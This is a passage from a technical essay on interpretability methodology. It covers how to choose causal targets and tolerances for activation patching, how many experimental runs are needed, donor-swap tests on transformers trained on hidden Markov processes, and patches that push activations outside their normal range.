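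Woodward replies that colour, food and tickling are separate variables because an experimenter can change each one independently. For example, a blindfold would block the effect of the card but not of tickling. The earlier argument for grouping parts of a layer separately uses the same idea.

#### Does the model's own computation settle the matter?

One could object that the model's own computation determines the right variables. If a network adds numbers by carrying digits, it has a carry variable no matter what anyone chooses to measure.

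*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) provides some evidence for this view. Sun and Toneva test whether two models use the same algorithm without identifying it. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting. They built a transformer for each algorithm and made 100 variants of each transformer, all at least 96% accurate.

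A target based on accuracy would barely distinguish these models, even though they differ internally. Sun and Toneva measured how well a linear map could convert one model's internal representations into another's. Their similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

The method still requires choosing a target. Sun and Toneva make variants of a trained model by altering components outside its circuit, and finding that circuit requires choosing a behaviour. They also note that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction. Using the whole computation as the target would not help much either, since nearly any two activations have different effects on the full next residual vector.

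The network determines whether a proposed grouping works for a given target. Woodward's test is conditional irrelevance, which holds when changing finer details makes no difference to the effect as long as the coarse variable stays fixed. A grouping of activations passes if replacing any activation with another from the same class leaves the target unchanged.

### Specifying the target

The following procedure makes the choice explicit:

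1. Phrase the question as a contrast. Blanchard reads "Why did the pigeon peck?" as asking why it pecked rather than not. "Why did the model write 'Paris' rather than 'Rome'?" suggests comparing two logits, while "Why did it refuse rather than comply?" suggests labelling whole replies.
2. Name the target, the readout, the decoding rule and the tolerance.
3. Name the contexts and the permitted patches. This includes the prompts, layers and positions, and whether the patches replace whole vectors or only some directions.
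4. Repeat the experiment with one finer and one coarser target.
5. Report all three results, including any that disagree with the main finding.

A study should also explain why differences within its tolerance don't matter for the question. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* points out that proportionality counts against lossy compression, which simplifies a cause by giving up some information about its effect. A tolerance also gives up some of this information.

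The next table suggests targets for four common questions. In each row, the finer target determines the main one, which determines the coarser one.

| Question | Main target | Finer target | Coarser target |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the model compute this step? | Residual stream a few layers later | Next layer | Next-token distribution |
| Why this token rather than that one? | Difference between their logits | Next-token distribution | Which of the two has the higher logit |
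| What will the model go on to write? | Distribution over sampled continuations | Next layer, with its keys and values | Next-token distribution |
| Is the behaviour safe? | Probability of a harmful reply to each prompt | Distribution over sampled continuations | Average rate of harmful replies |

The first row assumes that the patch is at the last position of the prompt. It also needs a tolerance.

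For the safety question, mistakenly treating a dangerous activation as equivalent to a safe one is usually worse than separating two safe ones. This favours a tight tolerance and a wide range of prompts, including some written to provoke harmful replies. The average rate alone could hide a large increase on a few prompts. The finer target will detect many harmless changes in wording, but it can also detect effects of a patch on the model's replies that the scoring rule misses.

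Running three targets also provides a check on the experiment. If the targets are in the right order and equality is exact, two activations can produce only four patterns:

| Finer | Main | Coarser | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | The experiment finds no difference |
| Different | Same | Same | The difference does not affect the main target |
| Different | Different | Same | The difference affects the main target but not the coarser one |
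| Different | Different | Different | The difference affects all three |

Any other pattern, such as agreement on the finer target but not the main one, indicates a problem. The finer target may not be a complete cut, a later layer may have magnified a difference that was within the tolerance, or the samples may be too small.

### How many runs are enough

An experiment can test only some of the prompts and patches that its claim covers. Asiaee therefore asks experimenters to state how they draw the prompts and patches and how they score each run from 0 to 1. For example, a run could score 1 if the patch changes the top token and 0 otherwise. A KL divergence has no upper limit, so it would need a cap. The claim is then about the average score over all the prompts and patches that the experimenter could have drawn.

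If the experimenter fixes the number of runs n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality shows how many are enough. To estimate the average to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

At 95% confidence, a margin of 0.05 requires 738 runs and a margin of 0.01 requires 18,445.

This calculation is not valid if the experimenter keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee solves this with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that hold for every number of runs at once. In the simplest version, the margin after 1,000 runs is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for a fixed sample. A version that accounts for how much the scores vary reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments.

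Experimenters who find a failure often want to test more patches like it, which would bias a simple average. To correct for this, Asiaee draws some patches from the original distribution and the rest from the suspicious ones, and weights each result by the patch's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the mixture. With an equal mixture, no weight can exceed 2.

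These guarantees apply to averages, while effect equivalence requires agreement in every context. If a patch never changes the top token in 1,000 randomly drawn runs, we can be 95% confident that it changes the top token in fewer than 0.3% of cases. That may be enough for a claim about typical behaviour, but it is weak evidence of safety if people can search for the prompts on which the model fails.

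### Donor-swap tests

A donor-swap test checks whether the members of a class are interchangeable. For each run, the experimenter patches in an activation from another run in the same class, and separately one from a run in a different class. If the classes are right, patching within a class should have little effect on the target, and patching across classes should have more.

If donors from one class have very different effects, the macro-variable has the same problem as the earlier average of two quantities. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* gives the example of total cholesterol, which can rise because either LDL or HDL cholesterol rises, and the two have different links to heart disease.

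#### A benchmark with known hidden states

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) ran this test on small transformers trained on sequences from hidden Markov models. Each process had four hidden states and six possible tokens. The processes all used the same transition probabilities between states, but there were three sets of token probabilities. In the easy version, three of the states each produced one token with a probability of 0.72 to 0.78. In the hard version, no token had a probability above 0.25 in any state, so the tokens revealed much less about the state.

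X trained five two-layer transformers on each version, and all 15 came within 0.02 nats per token of the best possible predictor. A clustering algorithm then divided the activations at one site into four groups, which X matched to the hidden states using the true labels. The table shows the average KL divergence, in nats, between the original next-token distribution and the distribution after a swap.

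| Hidden states | Donor from same group | Donor from different group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to observe | 0.009 | 0.236 | 0.227 |
| Medium | 0.007 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| Hard to observe | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The gap shrinks to about a hundredth of its original size, but part of the drop comes from the processes themselves. A perfect predictor that went from being certain of the first state to being certain of the second would change its output by about 2.5 nats in the easy version and only 0.07 in the hard one. Ratios are therefore useful as well. Donors from a different group had 27 times the effect of donors from the same group in the easy version, 11 times in the medium version and 3 times in the hard version.

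All five models in the hard version showed a positive gap, so the gap is probably not due to chance. But in a second test, X found no useful distinction between the groups in that version. It replaced an activation with the average for a chosen group and compared the output with the correct distribution for that hidden state. In the easy version, the divergence was 0.323 nats with the right group's average and 0.938 with a wrong group's. In the hard version, the figures were 0.0223 and 0.0228.

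#### The untrained control

A network can appear to have learned states that are already visible in its input. To check for this, X applied two other tests to untrained transformers with the same architecture. One test used the sequence of groups to estimate the probabilities of moving between hidden states. The table shows the divergence of these estimates from the true probabilities, so lower is better.

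| Hidden states | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to observe | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard to observe | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, the untrained networks did almost as well as the trained ones, probably because untrained networks' activations still reflect the recent tokens. Training made a clear difference only in the medium version. In the other test, which used linear probes to recover the belief states, training gave no reliable advantage.

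X did not run donor swaps on the untrained networks, so the benchmark does not show how much of the gap comes from training. The clustering algorithm groups activations that are close together, and any smooth function tends to give similar outputs for nearby activations, so an untrained network might also show a gap. Running the swaps on untrained networks would help, as would choosing pairs of donors that are equally far from the original activation.

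#### The same test for longer texts

The benchmark measured only the next token, at one site and one position. If layers are numbered from 0, as is usual, the site, labelled resid_post_1, is the output of the last layer. Patching it then could not directly affect later tokens, so a test with a longer target would have to patch an earlier layer.

For the whole generated sequence, the test could work as follows:

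1. Define the classes on one set of prompts and keep another set for the swaps.
2. For each test prompt, sample several continuations from the original model.
3. Patch in a donor from the same class, feed the model each continuation, and add up the next-token divergences from the original model.
4. Repeat this with a donor from a different class and compare the averages, both in total and at each token.

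Each sum, averaged over enough samples, estimates the joint divergence from the original model to the patched one. The results for individual tokens show at which token the difference appears. In the earlier coin example, it would appear only at the second token.

For a task target, the experimenter would let the patched model write its own replies and compare their scores prompt by prompt.

### Patches that leave the normal range

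A patch can create an activation that the model would never produce by itself. Grant and colleagues found that this is common. They compared ordinary and patched activations for three methods: adding the average difference between two groups, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's approximations, and swapping directions found by distributed alignment search. In each case, the patched activations had a noticeably different distribution from the ordinary ones.

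This can be harmless, as when the patch is unusual only in a direction that later layers ignore. An unusual combination of ordinary values can also be harmless. Suppose two features rise and fall together, so ordinary activations include (1, 1) and (3, 3), and later layers use only the sign of the second number. Patching the second number from (1, 1) into (3, 3) gives (3, 1), which never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because the second number is still positive.

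A patch is misleading when it produces the expected output by a route that the model does not normally use. This happens in the small network from Grant and colleagues described earlier, where only a patched activation turns on the third hidden unit. They construct the patch from these activations:

| Class | Ordinary activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) |
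| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0.5) |

The difference between the averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network classifies as A. The patch works only by turning on the third unit, but an experimenter might conclude from this result that the difference is how the network represents the class.

The result supports the claim that adding the vector changes the output to A in the tested contexts, but not a claim about how the network normally recognises A. Adding the vector may not have the same effect in other contexts, because the extra unit can cause dormant changes.

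Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any units that a patch newly activates, testing several contexts, and moving patched activations back towards the ordinary range. In their example, the nearest mixture of the two ordinary A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Using this mixture turns off the extra unit, and the network no longer predicts A. This safeguard is imperfect, because a mixture of two A activations is hardly typical of A if the network does not classify it as A.

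Grant and colleagues also added a penalty to distributed alignment search that keeps patched activations close to ordinary ones. On an artificial task, this reduced a measure of the distance between the distributions of patched and ordinary activations from 0.043 to 0.024, while the success rate of the patches fell only from 98.1% to 97.7%. The penalty discourages both harmless and harmful departures from ordinary activations, and they have no reliable way to tell the two apart.

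Using complete activations from real runs reduces the problem, which is one advantage of donor swaps over patching in a group's average. Some of the problem remains because an ordinary activation can still be unusual in its new context. For example, an activation from a French prompt might never occur alongside the keys and values from an English prompt.

### Signs of a poor choice

| Sign | Likely causes |
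|---|---|
| Donors from the same class have different effects | The classes are too coarse, or the experimenter formed them using too few contexts |
| Donors from different classes have almost no effect | The target ignores the difference, later layers compensate for it, or the classes are too fine |
| Two activations agree on a finer target but differ on a coarser one | The finer target is not a complete cut, the tolerance is too loose, or the samples are too small |
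| Almost every activation is in its own class | The target is a vector of real numbers and there is no tolerance |
| Every layer has the same macro-variable | The experimenter grouped whole layers by the final output |
| Circuits for two targets differ no more than repeated searches for one target | The difference comes from the search |
| An untrained network passes the test | The test detects structure in the input or the architecture |
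| A successful patch activates units that ordinary inputs do not | The patch uses a route that the model does not normally use |
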